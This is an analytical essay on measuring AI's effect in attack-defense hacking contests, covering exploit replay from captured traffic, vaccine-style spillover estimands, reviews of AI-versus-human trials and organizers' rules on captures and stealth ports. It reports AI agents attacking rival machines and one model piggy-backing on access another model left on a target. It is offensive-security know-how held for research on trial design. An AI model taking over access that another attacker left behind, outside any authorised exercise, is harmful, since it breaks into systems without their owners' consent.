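The team is the same in both games. It is more likely to receive an exploit in the mixed game only because some of its rivals have AI, so it is not a good stand-in for a team in a world without AI.

The two arms also face slightly different rivals within the mixed game. A team with AI has only four rivals with AI, because it is one of the five itself. Its chance of exposure is about 26%, compared with 29% for a team without AI.

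If every exposed team could copy the exploit perfectly, all ten teams would succeed when any one of them found the flaw, and all ten would fail when none did. Both arms would have a success rate of about 30%, so the measured gap would be zero even though AI had more than doubled the chance of discovery.

For less perfect copying, let *c* be the chance that an exposed team turns the captured traffic into a working exploit, and let *N* be the chance that nobody in the game finds the flaw. The chance that a particular team misses the flaw while someone else finds it is 1 − *p* − *N*. The team's chance of success is therefore

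*p* + *c*(1 − *p* − *N*).

*N* is the same for every team in the game, so it cancels when we subtract one arm from the other. The gap is (1 − *c*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀). If half of the exposed teams manage to copy, a 3-percentage-point effect of AI on discovery appears as 1.5 points.

The number of teams doesn't appear in this result, so a bigger tournament would only estimate the same wrong number more precisely. The result depends on the simplifying assumptions, especially that *c* is equal in both arms and that every exploit reaches every team in time.

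### Direct, spillover and total effects

In the usual theory of randomized trials, each participant has two possible results, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. Researchers can't observe both results for the same participant, so they compare the averages of two randomly chosen groups. This comparison relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, part of which is that one participant's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's results.

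Replay violates the assumption that a team's result depends only on whether that team has AI. In a ten-team game, a team's result may depend on which of the ten teams have AI, so it has up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible results instead of two. If only the team's own access to AI and the number of rivals with access matter, there are still 20. "The effect of AI" is therefore ambiguous until the researcher specifies which of these results to compare.

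Vaccine researchers have long dealt with the same problem. A vaccinated person is less likely to catch a disease and so less likely to pass it on, which also protects unvaccinated people. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* calls infections "dependent happenings" because the number of new cases depends on how many people already have the disease. A trial that compares only vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same town misses the indirect protection that both groups get.

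The solution is to imagine two towns, one where some people receive the vaccine and one where nobody does. In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran gave the comparisons between such groups formal definitions, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates. With games in place of towns and AI in place of the vaccine, they are as follows:

- The direct effect is the difference between teams with AI and teams without AI in the same mixed game.
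- The spillover effect, which Hudgens and Halloran call indirect, is the difference between teams without AI in a mixed game and teams without AI in a game where nobody has it.
- The total effect is the difference between teams with AI in a mixed game and teams without AI in a game where nobody has it.

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. Vaccine researchers subtract in the opposite order because they count infections, where a lower number is better.

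The next table applies these definitions to the ten-team game, assuming that half of the exposed teams succeed in copying.

| Team | Teams with AI in the game | Chance of exposure | Chance of a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 17% | 10.1% |
| Without AI | 5 | 29% | 16.0% |
| With AI | 5 | 26% | 17.5% |
| With AI | 10 | 37% | 22.6% |

The direct effect in the mixed game is 1.5 percentage points (17.5 − 16.0), the spillover effect is 5.9 points (16.0 − 10.1) and the total effect is 7.4 points (17.5 − 10.1). A trial run only in mixed games would measure only the direct effect, because it would have no game without AI for comparison. That leaves out most of the total effect if replay counts as part of what attackers achieve with AI. If the concern is that every attacker will soon have AI, the relevant figure is the difference between the last row and the first, which is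 12.4 points.

None of these figures equals AI's effect on teams' own discovery, which was 3 points by construction. The direct effect underestimates it because teams without AI copy exploits from teams with AI. The total effect overestimates it because it includes exploits that AI teams copied from each other and from teams without AI. A designer therefore cannot use any of these comparisons of working exploits to determine whether AI helps teams find vulnerabilities.

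The name "direct effect" can also mislead. According to *Interpretation of the individual effect under treatment spillover*, some researchers have argued that it does not always have a causal interpretation. In the ten-team game, for example, giving AI to one team without it and leaving its nine rivals unchanged would raise that team's chance of success by 2.6 points. The difference between the arms is only 1.5 points, because each team with AI faces one fewer rival with AI than each team without it does. If the researcher instead tossed a separate coin for each team, the number of teams with AI would no longer be fixed, and the two arms would face the same mix of rivals on average.

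To estimate spillover and total effects, a researcher needs some games with AI and some without. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that the unit of inference for the same effects of vaccination is the whole population, so a study needs several populations to allow for the differences between them. In an attack-defense trial, this means randomly assigning whole games to be played with or without AI. A single tournament counts as one population, however many teams enter it.

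### What a copied exploit does to the score

A team either has a working exploit or doesn't, and it keeps the exploit when another team copies it. But copying can lower the discoverer's score as well as raise the copier's. *Game Theory*, a post on the security company ForAllSecure's blog, describes the copier's gain as using the attacker's own energy against them, since the copier can send the exploit back or use it to write a patch.

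The rules of the 2020 DEF CON finals show how this works. Sixteen teams competed, and each earned a point for every flag it stole and a defense point for holding out while others were hit, as in 2021. Suppose team A finds a flaw, patches its own copy of the service and attacks the other fifteen teams. It earns 16 points a round, 15 for attack and one for defense, while team B earns nothing from the service. B then copies the exploit and patches the hole. A and B can now each steal from the other fourteen teams and earn a defense point, for 15 points a round each. A's score has fallen by one point a round, but its lead over B has fallen from 16 points a round to zero.

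If A has not patched its own copy, B steals from A too and earns 16 points a round, while A earns only 14. The team that discovered the flaw then scores less than the team that copied the exploit, at least until A patches the flaw.

A discoverer loses more to replay under the zero-sum rules that earlier organizers used. Order of the Overflow explains that each team then had a limited supply of points, that a stolen flag moved some of them to the attacker and that flags from a team with no points left were worthless. Suppose a victim has 100 points, never patches and loses one point for each stolen flag. Team A attacks alone for 20 rounds and takes 20 points. Team B then copies A's exploit, and they split the remaining 80 evenly. A finishes with 60 points and B with 40, whereas A would have taken all 100 if nobody had copied the exploit.

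Replay can even change the scores of teams that neither used it nor had their exploits copied. In 2020 the organizers scaled each category against its best performer. Attack was worth 35% of the total, so a team with 500 attack points received 17.5% if the best team had 1,000. If the best team used replay to reach 1,250, the first team's share fell to 14%. Differences of this size can decide a contest. The 2020 winner finished with 970 points and the runner-up with 968.

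Fear of copying also affects scores. The option of hiding an attack for half the points also existed in 2020, and teams used it for almost all their attacks in the first half of the contest. A team with a valuable discovery had to either give up half its attack points or risk other teams copying the attack. If AI helps teams make more discoveries, they will face this choice more often, and part of AI's benefit will be missing from their scores.

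One rule from 2020 could distort the measure of what teams discover on their own, as well as the score. The organizers, Order of the Overflow, closed a service as soon as any team had stolen 600 flags from it, which takes only 40 rounds for a team stealing from all fifteen opponents. Some services contained several vulnerabilities, and the organizers regretted that early closures had kept teams from exploring them fully. In a trial with this rule, an AI team that quickly exploits an easy flaw could end its rivals' search for harder ones. Teams without AI would then have fewer recorded discoveries, partly because they had less time to look.

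## Checking how trials with AI have handled replay so far

No published trial appears to have compared teams with and without AI in an attack-defense game of three or more teams, so nobody has measured how much replay distorts such a comparison. Some of the nearest studies compare people with and without AI but give them no opponents, while others put AI teams into live matches but include no team without AI.

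The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues gave AI to half its participants, and Sperisen and colleagues later ran AI agents on the same challenges. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned AI to people doing penetration testing (breaking into a network with its owner's permission). NeuroGrid, a puzzle contest, had separate entries for human teams and teams with AI agents (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*). *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) ran live matches between pairs of AI teams.

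| Study | Did participants attack each other? | Could they see the attacks? | Did several attackers share a target? | Did chance decide who had AI? | Could the study tell discovery from copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | No | No attacks to see | Unclear from the summary | Yes | No rival attacks to copy |
| Sperisen and colleagues | No | No attacks to see | Yes, at least once | No, AI did all the attacks | They noticed one case of borrowed progress |
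| Yu and colleagues | No | No attacks to see | No | Yes, within matched pairs | No rival attacks to copy |
| Balassone and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No, every team was AI | Not from the results, perhaps from the logs |
| Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No, every team was AI | Not from the results, perhaps from the logs |
| NeuroGrid | No | No attacks to see | Unclear | No, teams chose | No rival attacks to copy |

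### Trials without opponents

Participants in RAND's trial worked on three attack chains, which are complete attacks with several steps. They attacked passive systems, so nobody received a rival's exploit. On the easiest chain, technical participants gained 5 percentage points from AI, and novices gained 18. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant and excludes everyone who failed.

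In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. In a live game, a captured exploit could give a novice without AI a similar start by showing which part of a service to attack and how. Replay might then hide this benefit of AI, at least among novices who can read recorded traffic.

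The penetration-testing trial separated its participants more explicitly, giving each of the 40 people eight hours on a private copy of the same target network, which rules out replay between them. Yu and colleagues paired people mainly by penetration-testing experience, then randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code, a coding agent, running on a DeepSeek model. They checked every reported finding against evidence of what the person had done and scored its severity from 1 to 8 points.

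People with AI averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for people without it, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen people with AI and three without it got into the internal network behind the exposed machines. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI, though.

Of the studies in the table, this one gives the strongest evidence that AI helps people find flaws for themselves. However, it covers only one target network, which nobody was defending. It is also unclear how much the people contributed, because the same AI scored 76 in a single run without human help. That was above the average for people using it, although the AI never reached the internal network.

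The trial also gives reason for caution about identifying copies by their similarity, as Yam did. Yu and colleagues found that people using the same AI tended to follow similar lines of attack. Their averages imply that the 20 people with AI made about 306 findings, of which 104 were distinct, so each distinct finding turned up about three times on average without any copying. The figure for people without AI was about 1.8, though some of the difference arises because people who make more findings overlap more.

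Two people can make the same finding with different exploits, so these figures don't show how similar the attacks were. But if several teams use the same model, their exploits may well resemble each other. A researcher who treated every close match as a copy would then wrongly reject more discoveries from the AI arm than from the other arm.

NeuroGrid was much larger. Teams worked on 36 separate challenges over 72 hours, and the analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

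Teams in a puzzle contest don't attack each other, so no exploit could pass between them over a game network. The organizer, Hack The Box, described the event as the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind, but this is hard to accept because teams chose whether to enter with AI. Stronger teams may be more likely to choose AI. At another of the company's contests, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Skill also affects how much AI helps a team. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams in a live puzzle contest ended up handing whole tasks to the AI, and that whether this helped depended strongly on their expertise.

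### Access left behind on a target

An attacker can also benefit from someone else's work without recording any traffic. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code on the RAND challenges with two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They saw one AI model use progress that another had already made on a target, which saved time and money. They call this a piggy-back attack and warn that it could make it harder to tell who was responsible for a break-in.

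An intruder might leave behind a new user account or a program that accepts commands. Anyone who finds it can get in without knowing about the original flaw. RAND's summary doesn't specify what the earlier model had left or how much time that saved the later one.

The same thing could happen in an attack-defense game. Suppose a team with AI exploits a flaw in team B's shop and creates an administrator account with a weak password. Team C, which has no AI, guesses the password and takes a flag. C neither discovered the flaw nor received an exploit for it. A researcher who checked only C's packet captures would see C succeed before any exposure to the exploit and might record the success as C's own discovery. B could still lose flags through the account after fixing the flaw.

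Leftover access also makes results depend on the order of testing, because the second model tested on a machine may start with an advantage. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, a guide to testing AI attackers, recommends using each pair of attacking and target machines only once so that every test starts from a known good state. Organizers of a live game can't follow this advice during play, because teams attack the same running machines for hours.

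The summary of RAND's trial with people doesn't say whether each participant had separate copies of the targets. If some participants shared a machine, a person without AI could have benefited from something a person with AI left there.

Participants can get information about each other even from a scoreboard. *CTFusion* (2026) describes a system that enters several AI agents in a live puzzle contest under one team account. If the agents used the account directly, a challenge solved by one would appear as solved to the rest, and they could no longer try it from scratch. The system therefore tracks each agent's progress separately and submits at most one correct answer per challenge to the contest.

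Separate scores still don't show how an agent got a flag. A record of its actions can, for example if it shows the agent logging into an account it had never created. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses such records to study six models on 240 puzzle challenges, with two models as judges. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the six models studied, so human reviewers should check at least a sample of its decisions.

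### Live matches between two AI teams

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such defenders would also make replay possible.

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches with active defenders on a Hack The Box platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its own team's machine, while the attacking agent received only the address of the opponent's.

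The attacking agents gained initial access, such as the ability to run commands on the other machine, for 13 of the 46 teams (28.3%). The defending agents patched at least one vulnerability for 25 teams (54.3%). That difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when a successful defense also required keeping all services available, which 11 teams (23.9%) did. Six teams captured a flag, and only one of them also captured the more valuable flag that required full control of the machine.

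The defending agents could read the attacks against them. Their instructions included "Actively look for intrusions!", and in one match, on a machine called Opera, a defending agent listed what its rival was trying, including template injection, in which an attacker submits text that the server then runs as part of a web page.

Defending agents weren't instructed to pass attacks on to their attacking partners, nor were attacking agents instructed to ask for them. The software can run agents with a shared context (the same running record) or with separate ones. Balassone and colleagues don't specify which setting they used, so attacking agents may or may not have been able to see attacks recorded by their defending partners.

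The published log of the Opera match gives no good reason to think that one team copied the other's attack. The team whose defender described the template attacks did break into the rival's machine through the same flaw, but the defender had already found that flaw by reading its own team's code. If the two agents' log entries are numbered in a single sequence, the break-in, at entry 170, also came before the defender's description of the rival's attempts, at entry 178.

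The match also shows that a failed attack can expose a working exploit. The rival's attempts failed because the defender had patched its machine, but some of them might have worked on an unpatched one. In a larger game, the defender could have tried them on other teams. A defender that searched its traffic only for stolen flags would have missed these attempts, because a failed attack doesn't steal any.

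In four of the 23 matches, both teams gained access. If each team had an independent 28.3% chance, we would expect this in about 1.8 matches. Replay could explain the excess, but so could some machines being easier than others, and four matches are too few to tell. The statistical test treated the 46 team results as independent. This may not be the conservative choice that Balassone and colleagues call it, because the results contain less information if teams in the same match tend to succeed together.

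A match between two teams leaves little room for replay. If A attacks B, B can replay the exploit only against A, which knows about the attack and may already have patched the flaw. In a game of twelve teams, B could also use the exploit against ten others that may know nothing about it. The absence of obvious replay in a 15-minute match between two teams is therefore weak evidence about an all-day tournament.

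Both teams also had the same AI, so these matches couldn't produce a biased estimate of what AI adds. Replay could still have affected the comparison between attack and defense. If a defending agent reads an exploit and its partner replays the exploit, the team's attack rate goes up because of the defender's work.

The matches in CAIBench did compare different models. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues at the security company Alias Robotics tested the company's model alias1 against two others in 20-minute matches on ten machines.

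| Opponent of alias1 | Machines won by alias1 | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Here the attacking and defending agents worked "within a shared context", so an attacking agent could have used what its partner learned from incoming attacks. This could hide a difference between models, because alias1 could capture a flag by replaying GPT-5's exploit against it. The published timelines show when each team captured a flag, but not where it got the exploit.

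Teams probably had little to copy, because Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe the lack of successful attacks as the most striking feature of the timelines. The rules also made copying less valuable than in a normal attack-defense game. The flags stayed the same throughout the match, and the server rejected any flag that a team had already submitted. A copied exploit could earn points for each flag only once, whereas a copier at DEF CON could collect new flags every round.

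A later paper on the same kind of match suggests that sharing information within a team may help. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which has the same main title as the work by Balassone and colleagues, tested a team whose attacking and defending agents shared a context and a map of possible attack steps. Against a baseline team, it won 38.1% of matches and lost 33.3% on one machine, and won 52.4% and lost 28.6% on another. The percentages are consistent with 21 matches per machine, which would make the first result only eight wins and seven losses. Because the agents shared the map as well as the context, the result doesn't show that they gained anything by copying attacks.

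### Larger contests with a common attacker

AI has also entered live contests with more than two teams, but in a format where the teams don't attack each other. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes a regional college contest in March 2026 from the attackers' side. Two Anthropic research fellows entered a defending team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. The agents protected the same infrastructure as the student teams, received the same extra tasks during play and were ranked alongside them.

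The US national college contest uses a similar format. In 2026, ten student teams defended their networks against a group of professionals, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). One of the attack team's leaders said the team was expected to use custom malware the students had never seen.

A defending team in these contests can learn from a recorded attack but has no rivals to replay it against. Spillover could still occur through the attackers. They might try an exploit on one team and improve it before using it on the next, or give up on a strong AI team and spend more time on the students. Either would make the students' results depend on whether the AI team took part. Neither contest randomly assigned AI, and a single AI team couldn't show AI's average effect anyway.

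### Whether AI agents can copy an attack from a recording

No published study appears to have tested whether AI agents can rebuild a working exploit from a packet capture. Researchers have looked at the two halves of the task separately.

*GRIDAI* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that write rules for detecting attacks, which involves reading attack traffic but not replaying it. One agent receives traffic from an attack, identifies the vulnerabilities that the attacker exploited and writes a rule to catch similar traffic. This is easier than what a player has to do, because the agent already knows that the traffic contains an attack, and its rule only has to recognize the exploit rather than make it work again.

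*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys agents that build exploits from descriptions of known vulnerabilities. Such a description identifies the flaw in the program, while captured traffic shows only what an attacker sent and what the service sent back. A player in an attack-defense game can also study the service itself. The survey places 6% of its papers under exploit generation and only 1% under the analysis or reverse engineering of exploits.

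Current agents can very probably copy simple exploits. The wdub exploit at DEF CON in 2014 was little more than a single request, and Bao and colleagues' software could adapt many harder exploits without a language model. The piggy-back attack in RAND's tests also suggests that an agent will use any progress it finds from another attacker, although that agent found the progress on the target, not in recorded traffic.

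It is much less clear how much AI would improve a team's chance of copying an exploit, and this determines whether replay makes the measured effect of AI too small or too large. Experienced players already have tools such as Tulip, so AI might add little for them and much more for novices. Refusals could also reduce AI's value. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts. A model might also refuse to adapt a captured exploit, though this would not affect a script that resends recorded traffic.

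A separate reuse task that gives people with and without AI the same recording would measure how much AI helps with reuse. The 2014 DEF CON recordings could be used, but a model's training data may include published solutions to those services. Recordings from a new, unpublished game would avoid that problem.

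## Limiting what teams can see of the attacks against them

Teams can replay only the attacks they see, so organizers can reduce replay by showing them less traffic. This works only if the organizers control the machines. A team that runs its own server, as at CyberChallenge.IT, can record all the traffic that reaches it, even if the organizers withhold their own captures.

The DEF CON finals have worked differently for some years. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran the contest through 2017, ran the vulnerable machines itself and gave teams restricted access or none (*Finals*, 2017), mainly to rule out unbeatable "superman" defenses, such as a wrapper that stops a service from reading its own flag. This also left teams dependent on the organizers for recordings of network traffic. The Order of the Overflow (OOO), which took over in 2018, kept control of the machines and spent four years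 trying different rules for what teams could see.

### Delaying the captures

A short delay does little to prevent copying. Legitimate Business Syndicate let teams download recordings at five-minute intervals, and its 15-minute delay in 2014 did not prevent what looks like a wave of copying on wdub. Suppose a service stays in play for eight hours and the first team exploits it after two. With a 15-minute delay, the other teams have 5 hours and 45 minutes to use a copy of the exploit. With a four-hour delay they have two hours, and the delay must be at least six hours to leave them no time at all.

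Even a delay that doesn't stop replay makes the results easier to interpret. If captures arrive four hours late, a team that exploits a service within four hours of first being attacked can't have copied the exploit from its captures. The delay also gives slower teams time to finish their own work. In the earlier example, rivals' attacks cut the recorded rate of independent discovery among teams without AI from 30% to 20%. If half of the interrupted teams finish during the delay, the recorded rate rises to 25%.

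Delaying access to captured traffic makes defense harder. With two-minute rounds, a team may lose flags for 120 rounds before it can read the first attack against it. The delay also achieves little if teams can read the service's logs or watch its processes, which show an attack while it is happening.

### Holding captures back until a service is nearly played out

OOO's founders disliked replay before they ran their first final. In *The Order of the Overflow*, their proposal to take over the contest, Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe complained that giving every team the same program made stealing exploits from traffic "fairly trivial". They thought the game rewarded replaying an exploit almost as much as writing one.

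Order of the Overflow's rules for 2018, *A New Order for a New Era*, asked players to spend less time "ripping exploits off the wire". Each service had a color on the scoreboard. It started green, turned yellow when somebody exploited it, orange when several teams had exploited it heavily or play had reached a steady state, and red when it was played out. Teams received a service's traffic only once it turned orange. Order of the Overflow (2019) used the same rule the following year.

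In practice, OOO said, teams often got the captures when a service was almost ready to retire. The organizers thought this shifted the game toward reverse engineering and new exploits, as they had wanted, but regretted that it left players little chance to master their own network traffic. They gave no figures for how much copying fell.

This rule would cause a problem in a trial because the release time depends on how well the teams are doing. Suppose the organizers release captures once three teams have exploited a service. Without AI in the game, that might take six hours. If three teams with AI do it in three hours, every team gets the captures three hours earlier, and the teams without AI have half as long to find the flaw themselves. Fixing the release time in advance avoids this.

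The rule also protects exploits unevenly when a service has several flaws. Once teams have used an easy exploit heavily enough to turn the service orange, an exploit for a harder flaw may appear in its victims' captures as soon as a team uses it.

### Letting attackers pay to stay hidden

In 2020, OOO let attackers choose whether their victims could see the traffic from an attack. Each attack-defense service had a normal port, whose traffic the victim could read immediately, and a stealth port, whose traffic the victim never received. Both led to the same program, but a flag stolen through the stealth port earned half a point instead of one. The organizers wanted to bring back the study of network traffic without making original exploits less valuable. They took the idea from the choice real hackers make between working quickly and staying unnoticed.

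If a team sent an opponent any traffic through a service's stealth port, it got half a point for that opponent's flag in that round. An attacker therefore couldn't hide the revealing part of an attack and then collect the flag through the normal port for full value.

Whether a team should hide an attack depends on how fast the victims would react to an open one. An exploit that works on all fifteen opponents scores 15 points a round when used openly and 7.5 when hidden. If the victims read an open attack and patch the flaw after six rounds, the attacker gets 90 points. A hidden attack reaches 90 after twelve rounds and keeps scoring. But if the victims wouldn't have patched, hiding the attack only loses points. OOO's limit of 600 flags per service also meant that a team hiding every attack could get at most 300 points from a service instead of 600.

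Teams hid almost all their attacks in the first half of the 2020 contest and only later became selective about which ones to hide. Their choice seemed to the organizers to depend on whether the victim was ahead of or behind them in the score, whether the service would soon be retired, and whether the victim was good enough at reading traffic to spot the attack.

OOO also reported that teams had great difficulty defending against attacks sent through the stealth port. Some flaws are hard to find but easy to exploit once found. Victims normally see the attack in their traffic and soon patch the flaw, but with the stealth port each team had to find it through its own reverse engineering. In earlier years this had let one team dominate a service. The 600-flag limit contained the damage in 2020, but OOO still suggested that a future game should allow less than perfect stealth.

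A researcher could quantify some of this, because OOO released data on all the stealth and non-stealth attacks of 2020. The organizers' own account gives no totals, and its most precise figure is "almost all" for the first half. Flags from one service, bdooos, are unreliable. Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* explains that the system stopped placing fresh flags in bdooos at the start of the last of the four shifts, and that the organizers didn't notice for several hours. Teams that broke into bdooos during that time got flags that no longer counted.

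The organizers offered stealth ports again in 2021, but that year's data need more care. In their announcements, Zardus (2021) (Shoshitaishvili's handle) and his colleagues warned that the database was missing stealth events, so hidden attacks looked like open ones. They promised to rebuild the records from their own complete recordings. Anyone counting hidden thefts should check the count against those recordings and treat a long run of thefts by one script as one decision, since a script that attacks fifteen opponents every round produces 150 hidden thefts in ten rounds.

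### Encrypting attacks or withholding every capture

A stealth port hides only the attacks that players choose to hide. Organizers can instead encrypt all traffic to the services and keep the keys. The captures then show when connections were made and how much data they carried, but not the exploit. A team can still see that something unusual happened just before it lost a flag, but it can't copy the request or write a rule that blocks it by its contents.

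The service has to read the decrypted request, so anyone with full access to the machine can get around the encryption, as Kosovo Team 4 did with its relay. Organizers should record the traffic after decryption or store the keys, or they will lose the evidence of who attacked whom and how.

Unlike encryption by the organizers, disguises that players build could also differ between the two arms of the trial. If AI makes disguises easier to build, teams with AI will hide more of their exploits than teams without it, and the arms will contribute unequally to the exploits that everyone can copy.

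The strongest control is to give teams no captures at all. This doesn't stop the organizers from keeping complete recordings for the analysis, as they did with the stealth traffic in 2021. But a team without captures can still learn about attacks in other ways:

| What the team can use | What it can reveal | How organizers can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recording | The whole attack | Run the machines and give teams no access |
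| The service's logs | Requests and error messages | Keep logs private and reject patches that add logging |
| Process monitoring | The commands an attack ran and the files it opened | Give teams no account on the machine |
| Other teams' patches | The location of the flaw | Keep patches private |
| Scores and event data | That somebody has a working exploit | Publish them late or only as totals |

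Even without access to the machine that runs its service, a team could submit a patched version that stores incoming requests and sends them to a team member who connects. The 2018 limits on which files teams could change, and by how many bytes, would make this harder, although Order of the Overflow introduced them to prevent "superman" defenses. Publishing patches is also risky, because a skilled player can often find a flaw by comparing the old program with the new one.

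Event data show teams where to look for flaws, even though they don't contain the exploits. In 2021 the organizers gave teams a file with a nearly complete history of the game after a short delay, and they announced the first team to break each service as "first blood". Other teams could learn from such an announcement that the service had an exploitable flaw and roughly how long the first team took to exploit it. Under the definition used here, a team that then finds the flaw has still made its own discovery. But if teams with AI usually break services first, teams without AI learn from those successes which services deserve more time, and this is spillover even though nobody has copied anything.

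In 2020, OOO made it harder for teams to use access that other attackers had left behind. For many services, it ran 256 separate copies, one for each pairing of attacker and victim among the sixteen teams. If team A created an account on its copy of team B's shop, team C couldn't use that account because it connected to a different copy. Some services needed interaction between teams, so OOO couldn't separate all of them this way.

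### Letting chance decide what teams see

With a stealth port, players choose which attacks to hide, and AI may change their choices, so comparing hidden attacks with open ones doesn't work as an experiment. A team with AI that has several exploits for a service might attack openly with one and save the rest, while a team whose only exploit took all day has more reason to hide it. Teams presumably also hide their best exploits, which may be hard to copy anyway, so a low rate of copying among hidden exploits wouldn't show that hiding them prevented copying.

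Attackers can also treat the two arms differently. If teams in 2020 did hide attacks from opponents who were good at reading traffic, players might hide attacks from teams with AI, expecting them to read traffic well too. Teams without AI would then see more working exploits in their traffic, and the researcher could mistake this for a difference in skill. Halving the value of flags stolen in hidden attacks also complicates the scores.

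The organizers can avoid this by randomly choosing which services come with captures, while leaving every flag at its full value. They can do this in a single tournament instead of running separate games for each arm.

Suppose a game has twelve services, and the organizers randomly choose six for which nobody gets captures. Half the teams, also chosen at random, have AI. Teams with AI find a given flaw themselves 50% of the time, and teams without AI 30% of the time. When captures are available, half of the AI teams that fail to find the flaw copy an exploit for it, and 70% of the other teams that fail do so. The trial would then record these shares of teams with a working exploit:

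| | Captures released | Captures withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Without AI | 79% | 30% | 49 points |
| Gap between the arms | −4 points | 20 points | −24 points |

On the services with captures, AI appears to do slight harm. On the services without captures, the researcher finds the 20-point effect on discovery, provided that no exploits leaked in another way. As the last column shows, captures raised success by 25 points among teams with AI and by 49 points among teams without it, lowering AI's measured advantage by 24 points. A researcher can estimate these effects without tracing any exploit to its source.

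The comparison doesn't show how many teams copied an exploit, because some teams that copied one would have found the flaw later on their own. The captures raised the AI teams' success rate by 25 points, but if another 10% of the AI teams copied an exploit for a flaw they would have found anyway, 35% of the AI teams would have copied one.

The 20-point gap may also differ from the gap in a game where no service has captures. A team that quickly copies exploits for six services has more time for the other six. In this example, teams without AI copy more, so they would save more time and might find extra flaws on the services without captures. The measured gap would then be too small. Organizers can limit this by opening one service at a time, for the same number of hours each, so that teams can't spend time saved on one service on another. Attackers may also change their behavior when they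 know that nobody can copy them, as they do in the model by Bao and colleagues. The difference between the columns includes any such change.

Twelve services are a small sample, however many flags teams steal from them. If chance puts the four easiest services in the group without captures, withholding captures will look harmless. It is better to pair services of similar difficulty, judged by the pilot's results from isolated teams, and toss a coin to decide which service in each pair loses its captures. A second tournament with new teams could reverse the assignment, so that every service appears once with captures and once without.

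Teams also need a way to prove that they have an exploit after their rivals have patched the flaw. Patches probably come sooner on services with traffic captures, which would make late discoveries harder to demonstrate there. Legitimate Business Syndicate kept a secret extra team with its own copy of each service to check that its tests worked. A trial could let players attack a similar unpatched copy in private, which would record the exploit without exposing it.

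### Running the exploits for the teams

Normally each team launches its own attacks. Overseers Collective's *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal, 2025* (2025), a bid to run the contest, would have teams upload their exploits to the organizers' platform, which would run them in identical containers with the same computing power and network access. The Collective argues that this is fairer. Currently, heavy attack traffic can overload the organizers' machines, and newcomers may not know the limits on how often they can connect. In 2025, the organizers moved services to random ports, and teams had to rewrite their launchers at the start of the first day.

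The proposal isn't meant to stop replay and might speed it up. Each team would move a marker around a map, and while the marker was near a service, the team could watch live captures or download old ones. Uploaded exploits would have the same powers as the team, so they could read captures and submit patches themselves. The Overseers Collective expects teams to build partly autonomous programs that use the traffic to send attacks back or patch the service. Such a program could keep copying attacks after the team had moved its marker away.

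Organizer-run exploits would suit a trial well if teams had no access to the captures. The organizers would have each exploit as its author wrote it, with the time of submission, so they wouldn't have to reconstruct it from recordings that may be incomplete. They could run it against each opponent without showing the traffic to anyone, and run it again later to check that it worked. The time of submission alone wouldn't prove that a team discovered the exploit, because a friend on another team could have shared it.

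Uploading would probably slow teams down less than it seems. The Overseers Collective estimates from past finals that teams make major changes to their exploits and patches at most once every 20 to 30 minutes. A bigger drawback is that the attack has to run without its author. Under the proposal it would also have no internet access, so it couldn't call an AI model hosted elsewhere. These limits would be acceptable in a study of whether AI helps people write exploits, but they would make for a poor test of AI agents that adjust an attack step by step as the target responds, unless the organizers ran the model on their platform.

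### Keeping defense in the trial

Reading attack traffic is a defensive skill that a trial without captures can't measure. Players also value it. SRLabs describes traffic analysis as central to these games, and OOO introduced the stealth port partly because its own delays had made such analysis less important. AI may be especially useful here, since a program can read far more traffic than a person. A trial without captures might therefore find that AI helps attackers but miss an even larger benefit to defenders.

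This argument against withholding captures is good for a trial of defense but weak for a trial of finding flaws. A team can use the same recording to patch its own service and to attack another team's, so providing captures to measure defense contaminates the measurement of flaw-finding.

Researchers who need both can test defense separately. They could give every team a new service, the same recording of normal traffic with an attack hidden in it, and an hour to patch the flaw. They would then run the recorded exploit and some variations against each patched copy and check that the service still worked. No team would have opponents to replay the exploit against, and both arms would face identical attacks. Order of the Overflow already checked that patched services worked normally before installing the patches, so the organizers would only have to add the attacks.

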